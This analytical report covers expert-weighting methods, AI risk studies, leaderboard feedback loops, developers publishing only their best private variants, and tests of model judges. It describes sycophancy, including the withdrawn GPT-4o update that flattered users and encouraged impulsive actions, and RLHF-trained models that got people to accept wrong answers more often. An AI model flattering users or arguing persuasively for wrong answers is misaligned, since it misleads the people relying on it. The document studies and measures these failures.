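A reply to Bolger and Rowe, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), criticizes their evaluation for not using the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe responded in the subtitle of *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that "only experimental evidence" will settle the matter. The existing data come from studies that differed in subjects, experts and methods, and cross-validation is only a substitute for checking the answers to the questions that matter.

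Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tried to answer the critics by testing whether luck alone could explain the differences between experts. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each artificial expert had answers from randomly chosen members. If the differences were only luck, real panels should score about the same as shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that luck may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

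This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others, at least across the questions in one test. But such differences can be real and still too small to exploit, so the evidence doesn't refute the idea that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, although the researchers argue that it does.

Suppose two experts make independent errors, with an average squared error of 1 for the better expert and 1.5 for the other. The ideal weights are 60% and 40%, which give an average squared error of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, almost as good. If all the weight goes to whoever scores higher on a short test, and the test picks the better expert 70% of the time, the average squared error is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5, or 1.15. Equal weights are better, even though the experts differ in accuracy. If one expert's average squared error were ten times the other's,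 the same test would pick the better expert far more often, and performance weights could do better than equal weights.

The choice also depends on whether the organiser needs a best guess or a description of uncertainty. Hanea and Nane accept that equal weights often do well for best guesses, but argue that performance weights are better for describing uncertainty. For best guesses, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found that taking the median of the experts' combined distributions reduced the typical error by about 32% with equal weights and 39% with performance weights, compared with a simple average of the experts' medians. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no known-answer questions.

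In a US study they use as an example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200 with either kind of weight.

### What a citation count measures

A short test measures an expert's competence imprecisely. A citation count can be precise but measure something other than competence, and more citations would not correct that error.

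Citation counts depend partly on age, since older scientists have had more time to publish and be cited, as Cooke and colleagues concede. An organiser could count only recent citations, but would then have to decide how many years to include, and that choice could change the result. Giving older citations less weight raises a similar problem, because the organiser would have to choose a discount rate.

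Citation weights also depend on the size of a field. In a hypothetical panel of five epidemiologists and two hydrologists, each expert has written 20 papers. Each cites every other panelist in their own specialty in ten of those papers and never cites the other specialty. Each epidemiologist then has 40 citations from the rest of the panel, and each hydrologist has 10. The epidemiologists make up 71% of the panel but get 91% of the weight, even if all seven experts are equally good.

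Citations also reflect visibility. Researchers can cite only work they know about, and they may cite a paper to criticise it. Someone at a regulator or a water company may have years of practical experience and no papers. Under the counting rule in the nuclear study, a paper by two panelists counted twice, which further favoured anyone whose work a close group of collaborators often cited.

According to *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways* (Beshearse, Bruce and colleagues, 2021), the organisers of the US study that included the beef question used publications, along with experience and other criteria, to find the 182 people they first approached. They later used publications to help assign experts to panels on particular diseases. They did not use publication records to decide who was eligible, because doing so could have excluded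 qualified experts who rarely publish. They based the final weights on the experts' performance on 14 known-answer questions, which drew on unpublished data.

Citations remain attractive because an assistant can count them before anyone has agreed to take part, and the experts don't have to do anything. Known-answer questions require someone who knows the subject well enough to find suitable unpublished data, an analyst who can explain the scoring, and more of the experts' time.

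Some panels can't be tested. In the nuclear study, the organisers of one panel lacked the time and money to write known-answer questions, and those of another considered its subject too dependent on local conditions for such questions. Both panels could have used citation weights. But the results from the seven tested panels give little reason to prefer citation weights to equal weights, which take even less work and avoided the failure on the early health panel.

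### Weighting in AI risk studies

Organisers of AI risk studies face the same choice. LEAP selects prominent experts and rewards them for accurate forecasts, but other recent studies ask experts about harms that may never occur or are hard to measure.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how AI would change the chance that each step of a cyberattack succeeds. The experts gave best guesses and ranges, then revised them after a discussion, as in Burgman and colleagues' workshops. To combine the estimates, a program repeatedly picks one expert at random and uses that person's figures for the whole attack. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the weights are equal.

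The experts did calibration exercises, but only as training. The researchers came closer to a real test with one reviewer, who was checking twelve probabilities for attacks without AI. They secretly falsified three, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is reassuring about that reviewer, but it doesn't help determine how much weight to give the others.

The researchers also used an AI model as an estimator, and they did test it against known answers. They gave it descriptions of hacking challenges and had it predict how long the first human team had taken to solve each one. They could have tested the human experts on the same challenges.

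A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), compared the human experts with one another. It measured whether experts further from the group's consensus gave wider ranges, and it explicitly did not treat this as a measure of calibration against the truth. An expert who is confidently right when everyone else is wrong would do badly on such a measure. The study still found some probable mistakes without knowing the true answers. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting value for a risk and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for easy and hard tasks.

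Other studies control who takes part or how assessors reach agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, required at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. The job requirement admits people who don't publish. The research requirement counts preprints only if they are well circulated and show "evidence of community uptake", which is partly a test of visibility. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses "recalibration" when assessors' estimates differ widely, meaning a structured process for reducing disagreement rather than a comparison with known answers.

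Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that testing is hard because the catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened and records of near misses are poor. Even for cyberattacks, reports of damage vary widely between sources. The 22 experts at their workshop left open how to combine expert judgment with other evidence.

The nuclear study faced a similar obstacle. Its organisers planned to test experts on late health effects without a reactor accident, by using new data on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Organisers of AI studies could ask experts to estimate the results of unpublished trials that measure how much AI helps people with a dangerous task, or next quarter's losses from a well-recorded type of fraud.

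Such questions would test only part of what an AI risk expert needs to know. Hanea and Nane prefer test questions from the same subject as the real ones to those from a neighbouring subject, and questions about the future to those about the past. They also want test questions to have the same format as the real ones, since experts who do well on one type of task may do badly on another. Someone who can predict how an AI model will score on hacking challenges may still misjudge how criminals will use it.

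Testing is much easier when the panelists are AI models, because they can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models. Equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when unreliable models joined the panel. Screening human experts carefully does not guarantee that they will all be strong. The 530 experts in Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi's 49 studies had passed a selection process, but about three-quarters of them had calibration scores below 0.05.

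## How one score feeds the next

An AI model that tops a leaderboard gets press coverage and new users, so later judges may know about its earlier success. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter.

### A model of the loop

Let C be a system's competence, s its likability and R its reputation, all in points on the same scale. Its score is

M = C + s + λR

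where λ, the size of the leak, is the number of points that judges add for each point of reputation. The score then sets the next reputation:

next R = ρM

If λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, each point in one score adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points to the next. Suppose two systems both have C = 60 and s = 0, but one starts with a reputation of 100 and the other with none.

| Round | Famous system | Unknown system | Gap |
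|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 104.0 | 84.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 101.6 | 93.6 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 100.6 | 97.4 | 3.2 |

Both scores approach the level at which each round reproduces the score of the round before. Setting M = C + s + λρM gives

M = (C + s) / (1 − λρ)

which is 60/0.6, or 100. The initial advantage in fame shrinks by 60% per round and soon hardly matters.

An advantage in likability lasts. A system with C = 57 and s = 4 settles at 61/0.6, or 101.7, ahead of the more competent system, which settles at 100. The likable system would lead by 61 to 60 even without any leak of reputation, so the loop widens the lead, from 1 point to 1.7, but doesn't cause the reversal. With λρ = 0.9, the lead would grow to 10 points.

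If λρ is exactly 1, an initial advantage in fame never fades, and if λρ is above 1, the advantage grows. The scores then also rise without limit, which no real scale allows, so the loop would have to weaken at some point.

Blind voting brings λ close to zero, at least for names. But likability can also change between rounds. If a developer studies the votes and adds 2 points to s with each release, the fifth release is 10 points higher than it would have been, and the gain remains after the developer stops.

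### Songs with visible download counts

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported two experiments on how early popularity affects later success. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

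A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts, so downloads depended on more than the songs and people's tastes. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group. The songs that group liked best rarely did badly in the worlds, and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

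Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. It listed the songs in order of popularity, much as a leaderboard lists models by score, while the first experiment arranged them at random in a grid. Some of the increase may have come from position, since anyone who started at the top of the list reached the popular songs first.

Salganik and colleagues observed the whole loop, in which download counts influenced people's choices and those choices changed the counts. But they measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. Because songs have no checkable right answer, the experiments show how approval builds on itself but not how far it departs from accuracy.

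*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later music-market experiment with 12,207 participants, tested whether false popularity could become real. It showed new participants the songs' popularity in reverse and let them choose. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though this did not happen for the market as a whole.

A false lead can also correct itself. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this could happen if many people follow the majority but a substantial number resist and choose what is best. Their choices make the better option more popular, which gives others a reason to switch.

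Whether a better model can recover from a poor start depends on how people follow earlier users. Suppose 40% of users judge two models for themselves, and 80% of those pick the better one. The other 60% follow earlier users. If they choose each model in proportion to its previous share, a better model that starts with 10% of users has 38% after one round and 55% after two. If they all choose the leading model, the better model gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in every round and never catches up. An early mistake is therefore more likely to last when people use a ranking only to find the top model than when they spread their choices across models.

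### Reporting the best of several variants

A developer can raise a leaderboard score without improving the model by testing several versions in private and publishing only the one that scores highest. Each score depends partly on luck, and the highest probably benefited from it.

Suppose ten variants are equally good, and their measured scores vary around the true value with a standard error of 1. The chance that one scores less than x above the true value is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰. This equals one half at x = 1.50, so the highest score has a median of 1.50 above the true value. Its mean is 1.54 above.

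This can be converted to leaderboard points using Claude Fable 5.1's margin of error, which was 11 points after 2,906 votes in September 2026. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 5.6 points.

| Equal variants tested | Average gain, in standard errors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 |

Only 15 points separated first from tenth place that month, so a gain of 9 points could move a model up several places.

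*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers tested many variants on Arena. The audit covered 243 models from 42 developers and two million battles between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten from January to March 2025. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then published one model, which entered the leaderboard in second place.

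Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They used Cohere's models to test the effect of multiple entries. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. They did, and chance could easily produce a gap of 17 points. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from such chance differences.

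The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and gave two figures that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 13 points in the table above, so Arena's figure is plausible for equally good variants.

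Arena added that the gain disappears as fresh votes arrive. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and then collects 27,000 more, the first 3,000 are only a tenth of the total, and a lucky gain of 9 points shrinks to about 1. Arena planned to label a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. If 2,000 votes from private testing still counted, half of the lucky gain would remain when Arena removed the label.

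Fresh votes remove luck but not real differences in likability. Suppose ten variants are equally accurate, but their likability varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer with enough votes to find the most likable one gains about 15 points, and later voters will confirm that gain because they share the earlier voters' tastes. Arena argues that helping developers identify their best models is good. This is true if the score is meant to measure preference, but if it is meant to measure accuracy, the process selects models for the wrong quality.

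The critics and Arena also disagreed about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy for a few preferred companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. But it also promised that a future version would state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that smaller developers could easily have missed the opportunity.

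### Who gets the votes and prompts

Developers can also learn from the battles. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, a company whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving its models. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%.

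Arena disputed an earlier claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the total, putting the share at 40.9%. Most of the disagreement is about how to define "open". The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models, which disclose more about how they were made than open-weight models do. Including open-weight models raises the share to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Models also appear in battles at different rates. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in about 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This may create a feedback loop in which a high score brings a model more battles, which produce more data that its developer can use to raise the next score.

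Past data are useful partly because visitors repeat themselves. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts their models received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. A developer can still learn from the other prompts what kinds of tasks visitors bring.

To measure how much such data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model. Arena supplied none of the first copy's training examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. Against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the three copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

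The abstract describes the first result, a rise from 23.5 to 49.9, as a relative gain of up to 112%. Arena objected that no human had voted, which does limit the claim. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can improve a model judge's ratings, which may depend partly on style. The MMLU results don't show whether the answers also became more accurate, because MMLU tests different questions in a different format. Checking the facts in the answers to the 500 prompts would have been a better test.

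### Training on approval

Many developers train chatbots on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model rates highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

This process can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose that 55% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that doesn't. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the penalty has strength β, the theoretically optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20/β). With β = 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 times as high, and a chatbot that used to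 agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more preference data can't solve this problem. In the example, more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the same 0.20. Votes from people who had checked the facts could change the figure, so the argument applies only to more data of the same kind.

Evidence from real models is less clear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies are mostly observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training method. The paper formally describes how a bias in people's comparisons enters the reward and then grows in the trained model.

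The best-known experiment is already old by the field's standards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories. The model had to choose one of two answers and argue for it, and one of their reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. People then had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and earned twice as much if they judged correctly.

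After the model was trained with the Arena-based reward, people accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. A second experiment rewarded another model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for each task, much as student reviewers had checked programs in a pilot study. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with hardly any gain in correctness.

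In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the code and found serious flaws in this evidence. The training software cut each story to its first few hundred tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. In 86 to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model saw no story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

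Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer Llama model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. They retested only the Arena-based reward and did not repeat the experiment with human judges. They also accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

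The original finding is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training makes models misleading, but the two sets of results suggest when it might. Training improved accuracy when the reward could be based on the story. When neither the model nor its judge could see the evidence, training could only make the model more persuasive. Many leaderboard votes resemble the second case, because people often ask questions whose answers they don't know.

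### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

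According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It calls this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the ratings. The case is therefore strong evidence that a flattering model can pass a company's checks, but weaker evidence that the ratings alone caused the flattery.

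Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial with users wasn't an independent check on the training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, they will probably also prefer the flattering version in a trial, so the trial repeats the training's error. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also promised to change its core training techniques in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

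### Arena as a business

Arena now sells information about what its users prefer. According to the June news report *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), it opened a service called AI Evaluations in September 2025 that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026 the service was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times its December rate. Customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall quickly.

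The companies whose models Arena ranks are therefore among its potential customers. Arena has a financial reason to keep them satisfied, but also to protect the ranking, since analyses from a leaderboard that nobody trusted would be worth little. There is no public evidence that paying for the service changes a model's rank.

The sale of analyses matters more for the loop. A developer that knows where its model loses votes can raise the score both by fixing real faults, such as broken code, and by making the answers more likable. Smaller developers that can't afford the service have to learn from whatever data Arena publishes.

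Arena has begun to use measures other than votes, including the factual accuracy ranking of July 2026 described earlier. A developer can't improve a well-made factual score through flattery, so such a measure weakens approval's influence on the next model. The signals in Agent Arena, such as whether a user downloads a file, depend more on approval, because someone may download an attractive spreadsheet before noticing that its totals are wrong.

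### Which papers language models cite

Researchers also increasingly use AI models to find literature. If the models disproportionately recommend papers that are already famous, and researchers cite those recommendations, the papers' citation counts will rise further. Weights given to experts based on citations would then partly reflect which papers the models recommend.

*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments by Algaba and colleagues, in which models writing reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious journals and conferences. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models. Among the references confirmed as real, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 in their fields.

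If those field medians count each paper once, the comparison exaggerates the models' bias. For example, in a field where 90 papers have 50 citations each and ten have 1,000 each, the median paper has 50 citations. But the ten famous papers receive 10,000 of the 14,500 references, so the median reference in a human-written list is to a paper with 1,000 citations. A fairer test would compare the models' lists with human-written ones on the same subjects.

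In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the visible signs of reputation from 120 real papers on one topic in machine learning, each with between 50 and 500 citations. They gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the real titles and abstracts with invented authors and random years, but no citation counts or journals. Each prompt contained a random 30 of the papers and instructions to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten.

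The most cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the models' citations, compared with 15.6% if the choices had been random. The models largely favoured the same papers, and they favoured work on core methods over applied work. Even the best mixture of models kept about 55% of a single model's concentration above the random level, so using several companies' models would only partly reduce it.

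Eight human experts did part of the same task, and the most cited tenth of papers received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly the share expected by chance for that smaller set. One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison covers a narrow range of human judgment. Choices that look random spread credit more widely, but they aren't necessarily better, because they could pass over the most relevant papers.

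The models' shared preference might still come from reputation absorbed in training, if they learned which papers researchers cite and recognised them from their abstracts. Rewriting the titles and abstracts barely changed one model's choices, so that model wasn't relying on exact wording. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned a consensus about what to cite or reached similar judgments about what a citable paper looks like.

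They also repeated the task over twelve rounds, adding papers written by the models to the collection after each round. By the last round, the original papers made up 8.3% of the collection and received 15.6% of the citations. Every paper had the same chance of being shown, however often the models had cited it, so the researchers say this was not a feedback loop from citations to visibility. To create one, they could have shown papers more often after each citation, as a search engine that ranks by citations might.

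### Measuring a complete loop

Researchers have observed a complete loop in randomly assigned groups for songs, but apparently not for AI evaluation. Experiments with authorship labels show that a name can change a judge's score, and the training experiments show that preference data can make a model more appealing to a judge. No comparable experiment has tested whether a published leaderboard rank affects reputation (ρ in the model). Meta's private variants and the GPT-4o update are real cases, but neither had a control group.

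The evidence on names suggests that the reputation loop is usually weak for model judges. Popov's large test of filenames, for example, found only small average effects. So λρ is well below 1 and an advantage in fame fades, unless a small difference in score produces a very large difference in reputation. Likability is the greater concern because a developer can increase it with every release.

A leaderboard could measure the effect of rank by showing statistically tied models in a different order to different visitors. It would record which models people choose by name and how they rate the same answers with names shown and hidden. To test the training loop, researchers could run a separate experiment with several copies of a small open model. Over five or six rounds, they would train some copies on fresh votes and others on answers checked for accuracy, and give every copy the same factual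 test after each round. If the vote-trained copies kept winning more votes while their factual scores did not improve, the experiment would demonstrate the whole loop.

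## Testing judges against known answers

A judge that always picks the more polished answer will do well on a test in which the correct answers are also the more polished ones. The test has to vary correctness and polish independently to show which one the judge's choices depend on.

### A crossed test

Suppose an organiser collects 200 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer is more polished than the wrong one in 100 pairs and less polished in the other 100. A judge picks the correct answer 90 times in the first group and 60 times in the second, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

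Let c be the weight of correctness and p the weight of polish, both in log-odds. The two add up when polish favours the correct answer, and otherwise they oppose each other:

c + p = ln(90/10) = 2.20

c − p = ln(60/40) = 0.41

This gives c = 1.30 and p = 0.90, so polish influences the judge about two-thirds as much as correctness does. With 100 pairs in each group, p has a margin of error of about ±0.38.

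A second judge might pick correctly 75 times in each group. Its overall accuracy is also 75%, but the weight of polish is zero. If the wrong answer is more polished in 80% of real pairs, the first judge's expected accuracy falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%, while the second judge's stays at 75%. If the correct answer is more polished in 80% of real pairs, the first judge's expected accuracy is 84%, which is better than the second judge's.

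Style control uses ordinary votes to estimate how much style affects judgments, without information about which answers are correct. A crossed test, which varies style and correctness independently, can also measure how much correctness affects them. AuthorityBench uses the same design to separate the effect of a claim's truth from the effect of a citation's presence.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test reward models. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the correct and wrong answers on chat, mathematics and coding, so a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising the stronger author. Each answer came in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings. The researchers paired every correct version with every wrong one, which gave nine comparisons per question.

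The table shows how often four reward models preferred the correct answer. The values in the last two columns are approximate because they come from applying the formulas above to the first and third columns of results.

| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Average | Weight of correctness | Weight of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
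| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% | 0.56 | −0.26 |

The last two models have almost the same average, but one strongly favours elaborate answers and the other slightly favours plain ones. Skywork had the highest average among nearly 40 reward models, yet it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. On mathematics questions of that kind, it chose the right answer 28.4% of the time.

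The weight given to style may be partly justified. GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising the long ones, which cut them from about 350 tokens to 40 in the chat questions. A summary that short probably drops useful explanation along with the padding.

Liu and colleagues tested these reward models in 2024. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses their test to evaluate a method for removing bias from reward models.

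### Moving one cue at a time

An organiser can also change one cue in an existing case and see whether the judge's verdict changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with judges that look for the step where an AI agent went wrong. It takes cases where the judge chose the step that a cue pointed to, moves the cue but not the error, and records how often the judge's answer moves with the cue. A judge may also depend on a cue without following it, so the method checks whether accuracy falls when the cue moves.

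A control is necessary because any change to the input might affect the verdict. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that grade edited images, uses a sham cue as a control. A "bandwagon" cue, which suggests that other people approve, raised Qwen3-VL-32B's scores by an average of 1.27 points. The sham cue raised them by 0.06, which could be due to chance.

### SOS-Bench

Crossed tests measure what a judge responds to in prepared pairs. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that please a judge also do better on tests with known answers. Their SOS-Bench combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 items. They compared models' scores on it with their scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge.

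The table shows three models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each model is named after the data used in the previous training stage.

| Model | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
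| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose in all three cases, while scores for world knowledge fell slightly. The changes in instruction following are within the margins of error, but Magpie's gain in safety exceeds them. The judge may therefore have rewarded some real improvement as well as likability. The knowledge tests use different questions from Arena-Hard-Auto, so they don't show whether the answers the judge preferred were less accurate.

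Feuer and colleagues have too little evidence for their conclusion that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures. Across eight leading models, scores on Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, the true correlations could be zero or above 0.8.

In more direct experiments, they changed the best-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone by 96%.

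The comparison isn't quite fair, because sarcasm affects every sentence, while a false statement may take up only one line of a long answer. The judge may also have missed the errors, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers did. Either way, an answer could contain a serious error and still score nearly as well. Feuer and colleagues tested only one judging procedure and caution that others may behave differently.

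### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Arena's Preference Proxy Evaluations test the same judges on agreement with voters and on recognising correct answers (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). The agreement part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Arena users. The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts from five tests that software can mark, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following.

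For each prompt in the second part, a single model wrote 32 answers, and the judge compares a correct one with a wrong one. The model made these mistakes without being told to, so they are more realistic than planted errors.

The table compares two model judges under two sets of instructions, along with a reward model.

| Judge | Agreement with voters | Correct choices, average of five tests | Mathematics | Coding |
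|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard instructions | 67.3% | 68% | 86% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval instructions | 65.3% | 59% | 63% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini, Arena-Hard instructions | 66.5% | 63% | 81% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini, AlpacaEval instructions | 62.8% | 56% | 64% | 52% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 79% | 68% |

The Arena-Hard instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first, which may explain the large gain in mathematics. The instructions raised Claude's share of correct choices by 9 points but its agreement with voters by only 2. An organiser who validated the judge against votes alone would have seen little reason to prefer these instructions.

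Frick and colleagues then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, and entered them anonymously on Arena. After 12,190 votes, their scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. A reward model's agreement with voters predicted these scores better than its ability to recognise correct answers did.

That is to be expected when votes decide the outcome. The experiment identifies reward models that help a developer win approval, but it doesn't measure whether the trained models became more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, agreement with voters predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before.

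Even a test of correctness may not show which reward model is best for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that the usual accuracy figure treats all mistakes as harmful, although they affect training in different ways.

### Correcting many cheap judgments with a few checked ones

A biased judge can still be useful if an organiser measures the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method for doing so. The judge grades a large set of N answers, and experts check a separate random sample of n answers, which the judge also grades. If J is the judge's grade and Y the true one, the estimate is

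estimate = (average of J over the N answers) − (average of J − Y over the n checked answers)

The second term is the judge's average error. Subtracting it removes the bias without requiring anyone to know what caused it. The 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √( variance of (J − Y) / n + variance of J / N )

Suppose a judge marks 80% of 10,000 answers as correct. Experts check another 200 and find that 140 are correct. The judge passed 162 of these 200, including 24 wrong ones, and failed two correct ones. It therefore overstated the share of correct answers by (24 − 2)/200, or 11 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 80% − 11% = 69%.

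| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | ±0.8 points |
| 200 expert checks alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Judge corrected by the checks | 69% | ±4.8 points |

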